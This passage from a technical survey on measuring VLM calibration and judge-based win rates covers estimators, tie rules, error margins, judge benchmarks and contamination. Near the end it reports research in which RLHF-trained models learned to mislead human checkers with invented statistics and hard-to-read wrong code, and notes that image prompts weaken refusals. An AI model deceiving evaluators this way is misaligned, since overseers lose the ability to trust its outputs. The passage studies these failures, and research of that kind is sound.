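Roelofs and colleagues also compared two corrections. The debiased estimator subtracts the expected contribution of chance from each bin's squared gap. In the three-group example, this lowers the sum of squared gaps from 0.040 to 0.034 and makes the middle group's contribution negative, because a gap of 0.05 among 30 answers is smaller than chance would typically produce. Their own "sweep" estimator keeps adding equal-size bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. A dip in accuracy at higher confidence is probably noise, a sign that the bins have become too small. The sweep estimator did better than the debiased one on realistic models, but worse on perfectly calibrated ones.

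No estimator makes up for a small test set. In a simulation by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a 2% miscalibration took more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500, only miscalibration above 10% was reliably detectable. Many finetuning papers claim smaller differences on smaller test sets.

A recent comparison covers 17 estimators, though on classifiers of tabular data, with no text or images. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, built test sets with a known calibration error from the predictions of 176 two-class models. The two-class case also applies to a VLM's confidence in an answer that is either right or wrong. Their own method first trains a small model on part of the data to predict accuracy from confidence. For each held-out answer, that model only has to say whether the confidence $c_i$ is too low ($d_i = 1$) or too high ($d_i = -1$). The estimate is then

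$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\,(o_i - c_i)$$

where $o_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the small model gets every direction right in the three-group example, the result is 0.18. If it wrongly takes the middle group to be underconfident, the result is 0.15. Mistakes about direction can only lower the average result, so the method tends to underestimate where binning tends to overestimate. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same answers came out too high in 69% to 98% of the tests, compared with 13% to 34% for variants of the new method.

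For the ordinary ECE, however, 15 equal-size bins were about as accurate as the default version of the new method. The older kind of estimator was also better at ranking two-class models by their calibration error, and a paper comparing SFT with DPO needs such a ranking. Equal-size bins are therefore a reasonable default, as long as the evaluator uses the same number of answers for every model and checks that the ranking stays the same when the number of bins changes.

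An evaluator should also work out the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance. A program can mark each answer as right with a probability equal to its confidence, compute the ECE, and repeat this a thousand times. For the three-group example, the average is about 0.05, so an ECE of 0.18 is clear evidence of miscalibration. The chance level differs between models because it depends on how their confidence is distributed. For this reason, *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) argues that comparing two models by their raw ECE alone is unjustified.

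### Accuracy

ECE can improve without any change in the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is 0.20. If finetuning raises its accuracy to 80% and leaves every confidence at 0.9, the ECE halves to 0.10. Users benefit because 0.9 is now less misleading, but the model is no better at judging which of its answers are right. In an underconfident model, the same gain in accuracy would have raised the ECE.

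Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found this pattern across several families of text-only models. The larger one model's lead in accuracy over another, the larger its advantage in ECE tended to be, with a correlation of −0.67 between the two differences. They propose comparing models at equal accuracy by reweighting the answers of the more accurate one. If the two accuracies are $a_{\text{high}}$ and $a_{\text{low}}$, the weights are

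$$\frac{a_{\text{low}}}{a_{\text{high}}} \text{ for each right answer}, \qquad \frac{1-a_{\text{low}}}{1-a_{\text{high}}} \text{ for each wrong answer}$$

Say an SFT model is right 70% of the time with a constant confidence of 0.90, and a new model is right 80% of the time with a constant confidence of 0.95. Their ECEs are 0.20 and 0.15, so the new model looks better calibrated. Weighting the new model's right answers by 0.875 and its wrong answers by 1.5 lowers its accuracy to 70% and raises its ECE to 0.25, which reverses the ranking. In the experiments, reweighting reversed up to 53% of the comparisons between small and large models, depending on the kind of confidence, and, in one setting, about 60% of those between models with and without reasoning.

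The method has a serious drawback, though, because it can penalise a model whose confidence has risen in line with its accuracy. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time with a constant confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its ECE after the same reweighting is 0.10. Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default, but it seems safer as a supplement to the ordinary ECE. They also use a more direct check, which compares the two models' confidence on the questions that both got wrong. If the new model is more confident on those, its lower ECE may conceal worse overconfidence.

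Accuracy also affects the chance part of ECE, because $a(1-a)$ is largest at an accuracy of 50%. Raising accuracy from 50% to 80% lowers the chance part by a fifth. For image classifiers, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that different bin sizes could lead to opposite conclusions about whether more accurate models are better calibrated.

Cooling-weighted DPO improved both benchmark accuracy and ECE, so part of its lower ECE could have come from better answers. But in its calibration test, the probability of the top token was at least 20 points lower than under plain DPO, so accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the difference in ECE between the two methods.

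Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, found that trivial adjustments can look state of the art even when accuracy is reported with ECE. They recommend also reporting a measure such as the average negative log-likelihood, which would expose the earlier trick of giving every answer the same confidence. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 80%, and the other half have a confidence of 0.5 and an accuracy of 40%. Replacing every confidence with 0.6 lowers the ECE from 0.10 to zero but worsens the negative log-likelihood from 0.62 to 0.67.

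### Ties and margins of error

For win rates, the rule for ties can matter as much as the bins do for ECE. In the earlier example, a new model had 90 wins, 40 ties and 70 losses against an SFT-only model:

| Rule for ties | New model | SFT-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Count as half a win | 55% | 45% |
| Drop | 56.25% | 43.75% |
| Count as losses | 45% | 35% |

When ties count as losses, both models score below 50%. Two equally good models with 40 ties would each score 40% under this rule, so the new model's 45% still means it is ahead. A reader who compares 45% with 50% would wrongly conclude that it is behind.

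How ties are counted matters more when they are frequent, as they may be between an SFT model and the DPO model trained from it. With 18 wins, 170 ties and 12 losses, the win rate is 51.5% if each tie counts as half a win and 60% if the evaluator drops ties, which excludes 85% of the prompts.

With half-ties, each prompt has a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. In the first example the scores have a standard deviation of 0.44, and the 95% margin of error is

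$$1.96 \times \frac{0.44}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.06$$

The interval runs from about 49% to 61%, which includes 50%, so the verdicts do not establish that the judge prefers the new model. With the same proportions, about 300 prompts would be enough to raise the lower end to 50%. An evaluator would need about 620 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%.

This formula is unreliable for small test sets. If a model wins on all 20 prompts, the standard deviation and the margin of error are both zero, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals computed this way for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

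### Repeated verdicts

Asking the judge about each of the 200 prompts five times would produce 1,000 verdicts. With that many verdicts, the formula above would give a margin of less than 3 points and an interval from 52% to 58%, which would make the new model's lead look secure.

The five verdicts on one prompt are not independent, because they concern the same image and the same two answers. If the judge always repeats itself, the extra 800 verdicts add nothing. In general, with $k$ verdicts per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two verdicts on the same prompt, the true margin is larger than the naive one by a factor of

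$$\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

For $k = 5$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the factor is about 2, and the interval again runs from 49% to 61%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, cites a finding that properly computed standard errors can be more than three times as large as naive ones.

The simplest remedy is to average the verdicts on each prompt and treat the prompt as the unit of analysis. If a test set has several questions about each image, the unit should be the image, since a model that misreads an image may get every question about it wrong. Repeating the judgments still helps average out a judge's random variation, but only more prompts or images reduce the uncertainty that comes from which ones happen to be in the test.

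Using the same prompts for both models can also reduce the margin of error. Suppose a new method and plain DPO each face the same opponent on the same 200 prompts. Some prompts are easier for both, so their scores are correlated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing the difference between the two models on each prompt and calculating the standard error from those differences. If the correlation is 0.5, the margin of error for the difference is about 6 points, compared with nearly 9 if the evaluator treats the scores as unrelated.

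### Opponents and cycles

If a new method beats an SFT-only model by more than plain DPO does, it seems to follow that the new method would beat DPO. This holds only if preferences are transitive, meaning that a model that beats B also beats everything that B beats. Cycles are possible even when the judge is perfectly consistent on every prompt. Imagine a test with equal numbers of three kinds of prompt:

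| Prompts | Judge's order |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | A, B, C |
| Reading text in images | B, C, A |
| Describing scenes | C, A, B |

Suppose model A beats model B on two-thirds of the prompts, B beats model C on two-thirds, and C beats A on two-thirds. Any of the three would look like a winner in a paper that compared it only with the model it beats.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in text-only comparisons on the AlpacaEval questions. They showed the judge every pair of answers in both orders. For four selected trios of models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 4% to 8% of the questions, most often when all three models were closely matched. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, this rose to 21% to 23% for every trio. Position bias accounted for much of this, but GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles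 when its preferences didn't depend on the order of the answers.

Across all the questions, these inconsistencies mostly averaged out. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no trio whose overall win rates formed a cycle, though a few such trios appeared when they assigned the order at random and asked only once. The choice of opponent still affected the rankings. When they ranked the models 20 times, using each model in turn as the common opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same position throughout.

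Win rates also did not fit the Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo, as a contestant, tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Under that model, GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting ratings to all the results. On their 20 models, with length control, this raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. The gain is small, and 20 models require 190 pairings. A finetuning paper that compares an SFT model, a DPO model and a new method needs only three pairings, so there is little reason to leave one out.

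### Settings of the models and the judge

Decoding settings can change a win rate even when the models' weights stay the same. In the earlier example of the planes, the DPO model's win rate against its reference model was 55% with sampled answers and 50% with the most likely ones. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, it would be 57% if all the other wrong answers are "seven". The most relevant win rate is the one computed with the settings that users will have, though none is correct in general. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against changing the temperature just to make results less variable.

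The win rate can also depend on how the evaluator obtains a verdict from the judge. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) varied this method while keeping the same text-only judge. Suppose the judge scores answers from 1 to 9. It gives the first answer a 0.6 probability of scoring 7 and a 0.4 probability of scoring 8, and the second a 0.6 probability of scoring 7 and a 0.4 probability of scoring 5. The answers tie if the evaluator compares their most likely scores, which are both 7, but the first wins if the evaluator compares their average scores, which are 7.4 and 6.2.

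In tests on pairs with a known human preference, using the most likely score produced ties on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. In about 70% of these ties, the average score favoured the answer that people preferred. Choosing between the most likely score and the average score therefore changes the number of ties, and the tie rule determines how much this changes the win rate.

Asking the judge to explain before judging also affected the results, and no single prompt suits every judge. When Llama-3.1-8B scored one answer at a time, its accuracy on RewardBench, a test of preference judgements, was 69.6% with an explanation and the most likely score, and 79.3% without an explanation and with the average score. But when Prometheus-2-7B, a model built for judging, chose the better of two answers, leaving out the explanation lowered its accuracy on MT-Bench from 75.4% to 33.4%.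 Xu and colleagues found that asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason first reduced its position bias but produced more cycles, and that allowing ties made both problems worse.

Verdicts can also vary when the prompt stays the same. In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-8B five times on identical inputs as a judge of generated images, a different task from judging text about images. They measured its consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Across four datasets, alpha was between 0.66 and 0.86 for pairwise verdicts and between 0.52 and 0.73 for verdicts based on separate scores for each image.

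The name of a commercial judge may not identify its version. Two of the 20 models that Xu and colleagues ranked were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, released in November 2023 and April 2024. If a paper lists its judge only as "GPT-4-Turbo", readers can't tell which version produced the verdicts. Providers also withdraw old versions, so an evaluator who has to switch judges should rerun the earlier comparisons, including baselines, with the new judge.

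### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers save a model at several points in training, called checkpoints, and usually report the best one. If they choose it by the same win rate they publish, luck inflates the result. Suppose ten checkpoints are all as good as the opponent, so their true win rates are 50%, and each measured win rate has a standard error of 3.1 points, as in the example with 200 prompts. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would average about 55%. Neighbouring checkpoints give similar answers to the same prompts, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but with a correlation of 0.5 the best would still average about 53.4%.

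Choosing a checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its results on another removes this inflation. A judge's bias can still affect the result, because some checkpoint may have exactly the style that the judge overrates. Using one judge to choose the checkpoint and another for the published result reduces that risk, provided the two judges don't share the same preferences.

Picking the lowest of several ECEs has the same problem. A paper that claims gains on both measures also needs to report them for the same checkpoint. Otherwise, the win rate could come from a late checkpoint and the ECE from an early one, even if no single checkpoint achieved both.

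### What a paper needs to state

For ECE, other researchers need to know:

- how the evaluator obtained the confidence, what unit it applies to (a token, a claim or a whole answer), and what counted as right
- the number of answers, and the number, type and boundary rule of the bins
- the model's accuracy and average confidence, with an interval for the ECE and the value that chance alone would produce
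- whether the result comes before or after temperature scaling, and which data set the temperature

For a win rate, they need:

- the opponent, the prompts, and the decoding settings and length limit of both models
- the judge's dated version, its full prompt and settings, the order of the answers, and how the evaluator turned its output into a verdict
- the separate counts of wins, ties and losses, the number of verdicts per prompt, and an interval that treats prompts or images as the unit
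- how the developers chose the checkpoint, and on which data

A file with every answer, confidence and verdict would let others apply their own bins and tie rules.

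## What must a test set contain for the two measures to mean something?

Calculating an ECE requires questions with known answers, while evaluators mostly use win rates for open-ended requests such as "Describe this image". A paper that reports both may therefore have measured calibration on multiple-choice questions and preference on captions, in which case the gains it shows are on different tasks.

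Results on the two kinds of task can even point in opposite directions. *VisionArena* compares two finetuned versions of the same Llama model with 11 billion parameters. One is the official Instruct release, and the other learned from 100,000 conversations between users and strong VLMs:

| Test | Official release | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| WildVision-Bench (a judge's preferences) | 47.2 | 56.9 |
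| MMMU (college-level questions) | 50.7 | 43.0 |
| HallusionBench (hallucinations and visual illusions) | 48.6 | 45.2 |

The second model was far ahead on preference but behind on two tests with fixed answers. It was slightly ahead on a third, MME. The official release was trained on over 3 million examples, which may explain its lead in knowledge.

Style also matters more on open-ended prompts. In *VisionArena*'s Bradley-Terry model of users' votes, response length had a coefficient of 0.46 for captioning and 0.19 for homework problems. The paper's explanation is that most VLMs can describe the main content of an image, so users choose between captions by style.

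### Using the same questions for both

One solution is to ask questions that have a known answer but also need an explanation, such as "How many planes are there, and where is each one?" The count determines whether the answer is right, and a judge can compare the full responses.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs for visual reasoning problems in a similar way. The preferred response has the right answer and, according to all three annotators, no major error in its reasoning. The rejected response has either a wrong answer or a right answer with reasoning that all three annotators found seriously flawed. A verdict on such a pair can therefore reflect the quality of the reasoning, which a plain accuracy score doesn't measure.

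Long captions need to be checked claim by claim. An AI model splits each caption into single claims, such as "there are four planes" and "the sky is clear". The evaluator obtains a confidence for each claim, for instance with a self-check, and a person marks the claim as true or false. From these confidences and labels, the evaluator can compute a claim-level ECE for the same captions that the judge compares. The evaluator can also compute separate win rates for prompts on which the new model made fewer, as many, or more false claims than its opponent. If the new model often wins when it made more false claims, the judge is probably rewarding style.

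The test set mainly requires annotators' time. If three models each write 500 captions with ten claims per caption, the resulting 15,000 claims take one annotator about 83 hours at 20 seconds per claim. Comparing the three pairs of models on the same 500 prompts takes another 25 hours at one minute per comparison.

An AI checker is cheaper, but its errors distort the ECE. Suppose a model is right on 95% of its claims and has a confidence of 0.95 in each. If the checker mislabels 5% of true claims and 5% of false ones, it will mark only 90.5% of the claims as true, and the model will look overconfident by 4.5 points even though it is perfectly calibrated. Checking claims also misses omissions. A caption with three safe claims can have a perfect score, so the evaluator needs a list of what a good caption should mention.

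### Faults in image tests

A VLM can answer some questions about images without using the image, such as "What colour is the banana?", by guessing yellow. To detect this, an evaluator can run the test again with the images removed. Suppose a VLM gets 70% of four-option questions right with the images and 45% without them. Random guessing would give 25%, so the wording of the questions and general knowledge account for 20 points.

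The evaluator can then report accuracy, ECE and win rate for the questions that need the image. Dropping every question the model gets right once without the image would be too strict, because lucky guesses would remove a quarter of the good questions. Dropping a question only after three right answers, with the options reshuffled each time, reduces that loss to under 2%.

The judge needs the same check. *VisTW* (2025), a benchmark for VLMs in Traditional Chinese, compares scores from model judges with human scores. Individual judges generally did better with the image, but the average of all the judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.846 with or without it. The test set probably contains few fluent answers that are wrong about the image. An evaluator testing whether a judge uses the image should add some, such as a well-written caption that gives the wrong number of planes.

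The test images may also have been in the model's training data. Suppose the model has memorized 30% of them, and its confidence and accuracy on those are both 0.98. On the rest, its confidence is 0.85 and its accuracy is 0.70. Its measured ECE is then about 0.10, but users with new images will see a gap of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy.

Finetuning data can easily contain copies of test images. *VisionArena*'s 200,000 chat conversations contain only 62% as many distinct images as conversations. If a developer split these conversations at random, many images would end up in both the training and the test set. The developer can prevent this by searching for near-identical images and keeping all conversations about the same image on one side of the split.

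Outsiders usually can't search a model's pretraining data for test images, so they need new ones. *CHIRP* (2025) has 104 open-ended questions about images that DALL-E 3, an image generator, made for the test. No model can have seen these images before the benchmark's release, but they may differ from users' photographs. The set is also small, so a win rate has a margin of error of about 8 points, assuming the same spread of verdicts as in the earlier 200-prompt example.

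Another check is to replace a test image with a new picture of the same thing. *MM-OPERA* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) did this in a test of association, which asks, for example, what an armadillo and Kevlar have in common (both protect). GPT-4o's scores hardly changed with the new pictures, while some other models' scores changed substantially. A model may score lower on new pictures because it remembered the old ones, or just because it is sensitive to small visual details.

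A narrow mix of prompts can favour one model. In *VisionArena*, people who compared two anonymous models asked for more captions, jokes and creative writing, while people who chatted with one model asked more about homework, code and diagrams. The votes therefore come from a different mix of tasks than ordinary use. InternVL2-26B ranked ninth of 17 models overall, but seventh for captions, fourth in Chinese and fourteenth in Russian. Separate win rates for each type of prompt would show such differences, but they can't make up for missing types. *VisionArena* has few prompts about medicine, maps or help with everyday vision.

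Many test sets also lack unanswerable questions, which puts cautious models at a disadvantage. In *MM-OPERA*, every pair of items has a connection. Gemini 1.5 Pro often replied that the items were unrelated, and it got one point out of four on nearly 20% of a sample of 500 questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash got one point on fewer than 10%, because it tended to offer a superficial link where Pro declined to give one. On the full set of such questions, Flash scored 55.9% and Pro 45.3%. Including pairs with no real connection might have narrowed this gap.

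Unanswerable questions also affect calibration. A VLM that answers every question with a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero. If a fifth of the questions had no answer and the model answered them just as confidently, its accuracy would be 64% and its ECE 0.16. Qwen3-VL failed in this way before its calibration training, staying fairly confident on mathematics problems without their images.

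An evaluator can write unanswerable questions by asking about something outside the frame or by covering the relevant object. The results should also include how often the model declines to answer answerable questions, because a model that always declines would get every unanswerable question right.

### WildVision-Bench and later test sets

WildVision-Bench (2024) was an early attempt to predict public votes with a fixed set of prompts. It contains the 500 prompts on which GPT-4o compared VLMs with Claude 3 Sonnet in the earlier example. Lu and colleagues started with prompts from users of their arena, filtered out unsafe images, removed duplicates and sampled for variety. Experts also annotated 50 examples to start a hidden set, which Lu and colleagues planned to keep updating to avoid contamination.

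The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the arena's, but the models were easy to tell apart, which makes the result less impressive. Their reported win rates ranged from 7.8% to 80.6%, whereas an SFT model and the DPO model trained from it may differ by only a few points.

Agreement on single votes was much weaker. Lu and colleagues compared GPT-4V's verdicts with users' votes using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.56 for votes that picked a winner and 0.34 when ties and "both bad" votes were included. The researchers chose GPT-4o as the benchmark's judge because it agreed with people more than GPT-4V did.

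The dataset introduced in *VisionArena* includes VisionArena-Bench, which also has 500 prompts from real users. Its developers grouped English, single-turn prompts by topic and drew equally from each group. Each model's answers are compared with GPT-4-Turbo's, and GPT-4o judges each pair in both orders. The resulting ranking of 16 VLMs had a 97.3% correlation with Chatbot Arena's October 2024 leaderboard, compared with 80.2% for WildVision-Bench. Judging by Kendall's tau, a second measure of agreement, VisionArena-Bench put about 6 of the 120 pairs of models in the wrong order and WildVision-Bench about 18. VisionArena-Bench had an advantage because its prompts came from the same website as the leaderboard.

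Both benchmarks are out of date. If two current VLMs beat a 2024 opponent on 96% and 97% of prompts, these win rates hardly show which is better. The judge, GPT-4o, is also outdated. It picked the better response in 51.9% of the visual reasoning pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, where chance would give 50%.

### Benchmarks for judges

Several benchmarks test the judges themselves. Each consists of pairs of responses with a known preference, and a judge's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it picks the preferred one.

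VL-RewardBench covers general requests, hallucination and mathematical reasoning. In January 2025, *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) reported 65.8% overall accuracy on this benchmark for its own reward model, the highest among open models at the time. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) also covers knowledge, safety and visual question answering, and its best judges reached 72%. Its successor, *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. Three involve generating or editing images, so only the fourth, visual reasoning, is close to what a VLM does.

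Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, introduced MM-JudgeBench, which tests judges in 25 languages. One half is a translation of VL-RewardBench, and the other consists of questions about charts. They tested 22 judges, but only the open models on the chart half. The best scores in these papers are:

| Benchmark | Pairs | Source of the labels | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
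| VL-RewardBench | about 1,240 | Human preferences | GPT-5, 81.7% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | about 5,000 | Experts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, 72% |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, visual reasoning | 1,000 | Known answers and three annotators | Gemini 3 Pro, about 80% |
| MM-JudgeBench, general half | 31,000 | Translated from VL-RewardBench | GPT-5, 81.3% |
| MM-JudgeBench, chart half | 30,000 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-32B, 67.4% |

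The chart scores measure agreement with GPT-5, which isn't the same as being right. Three people checked 300 of GPT-5's verdicts, and at least two of the three agreed with it 93.5% of the time.

GPT-5 was almost as accurate in Kazakh (80.6%) as in English, but Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy fell from 69.6% in English to 62.0% in Kazakh. Part of such a drop can come from the translation. When Laskar and colleagues used a weaker translator, Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy across languages fell from 68.8% to 58.1%.

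An overall score can also hide a weakness on the prompts that matter most for win rates. On the translated VL-RewardBench, GPT-5 was right on 87.7% of the mathematics pairs and 83.6% of the hallucination pairs, but only 60.9% of the general-request pairs. *BaseReward* (2025) summarizes VL-RewardBench results with both overall accuracy, which counts every pair equally, and macro accuracy, which counts every category equally. For GPT-5, these are 81.3% and about 77.4%.

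The judge was therefore most accurate on questions that an answer key could often score instead, and least accurate on open-ended requests. Some of the gap may come from the labels, since people also disagree more about open-ended answers.

### Clear-cut pairs and close ones

A judge that is accurate on these benchmarks may still be inaccurate when comparing two similar models. For their image-generation tasks, Hu and colleagues removed pairs when annotators disagreed widely, called a tie or had only a slight preference. They also removed pairs that were too easy for model judges. About half of the pairs remained, and people agreed on 95.6% of them. This filtering gives reliable labels but excludes many of the close pairs that two versions of one VLM would produce. Even among the remaining pairs, judges agreed with people up to 12% less often when both responses came from the same model.

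Subtle differences also seem harder to judge in visual reasoning. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) reports separate results for pairs of text-only responses. Gemini 3 Pro chose a right answer over a wrong one 82.5% of the time. When both answers were right but one had flawed reasoning, it chose the better response 75.5% of the time. GPT-5 scored similarly, at 80.3% and 75.9%. The second figure for each judge is based on only 112 pairs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

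Suppose a judge is right on 80% of clear-cut pairs, but on pairs of equal quality it picks the longer answer 70% of the time. A new model always writes longer answers than its SFT baseline. The two are equally good on 60% of prompts, and each is clearly better on 20%. The new model's win rate will be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%, although neither model is better overall.

Researchers also disagree about how well benchmark scores predict a judge's usefulness. *RewardBench 2*, which is text-only, notes that progress on such benchmarks has not brought matching gains when developers use reward models in training. Hu and colleagues found that benchmark scores correlate strongly with a judge's performance when it is instead used to pick the best of several responses to each prompt. Choosing among varied responses is easier than detecting a small average difference between two models.

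### Checking the judge on the test set itself

*MM-OPERA* shows how to check a judge on the questions it will be used for. Huang and colleagues compared 300 of GPT-4o's scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, with scores given by eight people. The scores matched exactly in 78.3% of cases and never differed by more than one point.

The average difference was 0.077 points. If all the scores were whole numbers, about 44 of the 65 mismatches went in one direction and 21 in the other. The judge therefore tended to be a little too generous or too strict. That wouldn't affect a comparison if it applied equally to both models, but an average over all models can't show whether it did.

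The match rate also needs a baseline. Many responses in *MM-OPERA* got a score of 2, so two people who gave scores at random in the same proportions would often agree. Because the judge scored one response at a time, the check also doesn't show how often it would pick the better of two. A win rate still needs human comparisons of the two models' answers.

### A verdict for two bad answers

A judge should be able to mark both answers as bad. In *VisionArena*, users did so in 11% of comparisons on captions, 14% on creative writing, 29% on coding and 31% on homework.

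A new model with 60 wins, 40 losses and 100 ties on 200 prompts has a win rate of 55% if ties count as half a win. But if all the ties are pairs of bad answers, at least half of the model's answers are bad. Counting "both good" and "both fail" ties separately shows whether this is the case.

A "both bad" verdict is hard to give reliably, and Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4V had trouble recognising such cases. An answer key is more dependable where one exists. For captions, the evaluator can use claim labels and decide in advance what counts as failure, such as any false claim about the main subject. The judge then has to compare only the style and completeness of answers that pass.

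### Calibration on unfamiliar data

Finetuning can improve calibration on one kind of image and leave it poor on others. The calibration test for cooling-weighted DPO used COCO images for both training and probing, so it can't show whether the gain extends to X-rays or scanned invoices.

A broader test would use new images of the familiar kind, then images from another field, then a new type of question. Changing one thing at a time helps show what causes a problem. The evaluator should fit any temperature on familiar data and keep it fixed, because users rarely have labelled examples for each new task. The text-only results of Jin and colleagues showed that a temperature fitted this way can make calibration worse on new questions.

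Suppose a VLM has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 80% on everyday photographs, but an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 55% on X-rays. Its overconfidence grows from 5 to 25 points because accuracy falls much further than confidence. A second model with the same ECE on photographs and the same accuracy on X-rays could have an average confidence of 0.60 on X-rays, which would make it overconfident by only 5 points.

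## Do better calibration and a higher win rate show that a model is better aligned?

A paper that reports a lower ECE and a higher win rate, and concludes that its VLM is better aligned, relies on three premises:

1. The evaluators measured both numbers correctly.
2. The numbers reflect what people want and what is true to the image.
3. The result holds for prompts and users outside the test set.

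Binning choices, tie rules and biased judges can each make the first premise false. Even if it is true, the other two can fail, in different ways for calibration and for win rates.

### What calibration leaves open

ECE can fall without any answer changing. Temperature scaling doesn't affect greedy answers, yet it lowered the ECE of the text-only Llama-3.1-Tulu from 0.195 to 0.113 in tests by Xiao, Hou and colleagues. If a judge compared the model's greedy answers before and after scaling, every pair would be identical and the win rate would be 50%. Against any other opponent, a consistent judge would give both versions the same win rate.

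The win rate can also change while ECE stays the same. A VLM that learns to write livelier captions may win more comparisons with no change in its confidence on multiple-choice questions. A large drop in ECE can come with a small change in win rate. Calibration-aware finetuning cut Llama-3.1-Tulu's ECE to 0.024, but its win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval rose only from 21.4% to 22.6%.

A perfectly calibrated model can be wrong most of the time. For example, a model that guesses randomly on four-option questions and reports 25% confidence is calibrated but wrong on about 75% of them. A calibrated model can also give harmful help. Suppose a model explains how to break the locks shown in photographs, always with 95% confidence, and 95% of its explanations are correct. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero even if it should have refused, because ECE only compares confidence with accuracy.

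Refusals need a separate test, and for VLMs that test has to include images. *MMAligner* (2026) compared unsafe requests written as plain text with requests of the same meaning that included an image. Across four open models, the average refusal rate fell by 31.61% with an image. To find out whether the models had missed the harmful intent, the paper used GPT-5.4-mini to check whether their answers addressed the request. It concluded that the failure was in the models' safety training rather than their perception.

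### Why calibration still matters

The case for calibration is that people and programs can act on a confidence they can believe. Xiao, Hou and colleagues warn that overconfident models invite misplaced reliance, particularly in law and healthcare. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs $k$ points, and passing the question to a person is worth nothing. Answering at confidence $c$ then pays off on average if

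$$c - k(1-c) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad c > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4, so the system should answer only when its confidence is above 0.8. An overconfident VLM with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 70% would answer and lose half a point per question on average. If temperature scaling lowers its confidence to 0.7, the system passes those questions to a person and avoids the loss. Temperature scaling therefore makes the system safer without changing the model's greedy answers.

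This benefit requires, first, that the system or the user use the model's confidence. If an app ignores it and shows only "There are four planes", better calibrated token probabilities don't help the user. Second, confidence has to separate right answers from wrong ones, or the system can't use it to filter out the wrong ones. A confidence threshold chosen on everyday photographs may also fail on X-rays.

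### When people accept more wrong answers

People can prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its truth, and training can exploit this. This limits win rate as a measure of alignment, even though it seems closer to alignment than calibration does because it records what a judge wants. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested text-only models with about 7 billion parameters that had already gone through SFT, comparing them before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

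In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the second task, ten students had ten minutes to check a Python program and could run their own tests. Each model answered 250 questions per task, and the evaluators didn't know which model had written an answer.

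Accuracy barely changed after the reinforcement learning, but people approved of more answers. The table also shows how often they accepted a wrong answer, on questions that both versions got wrong:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 54.7% |
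| Reading, reward learned from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 53.0% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 57.2% |

The last column is a calculation, not a result of the study. It assumes that people prefer an answer they accept to one they reject and call every other comparison a tie. The win rate is then 50% plus half the rise in approval. A new model could therefore have a 55% win rate without being right more often.

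Most evaluators made more errors on the later model's work, though they hadn't become careless. Those checking programs spent slightly longer on it (558 seconds against 540). Wen and colleagues found that the trained models had become better at defending wrong answers by inventing statistics, quoting selectively and arguing more consistently. The models' wrong programs were also harder to read and passed human-written tests more often.

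Another experiment suggests that the reward is the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. The size of the effect probably depends on the time limit, and it may differ for images. People can recount four planes in a few seconds, but few can check a confident description of a chest X-ray.

### When judges reward style over knowledge

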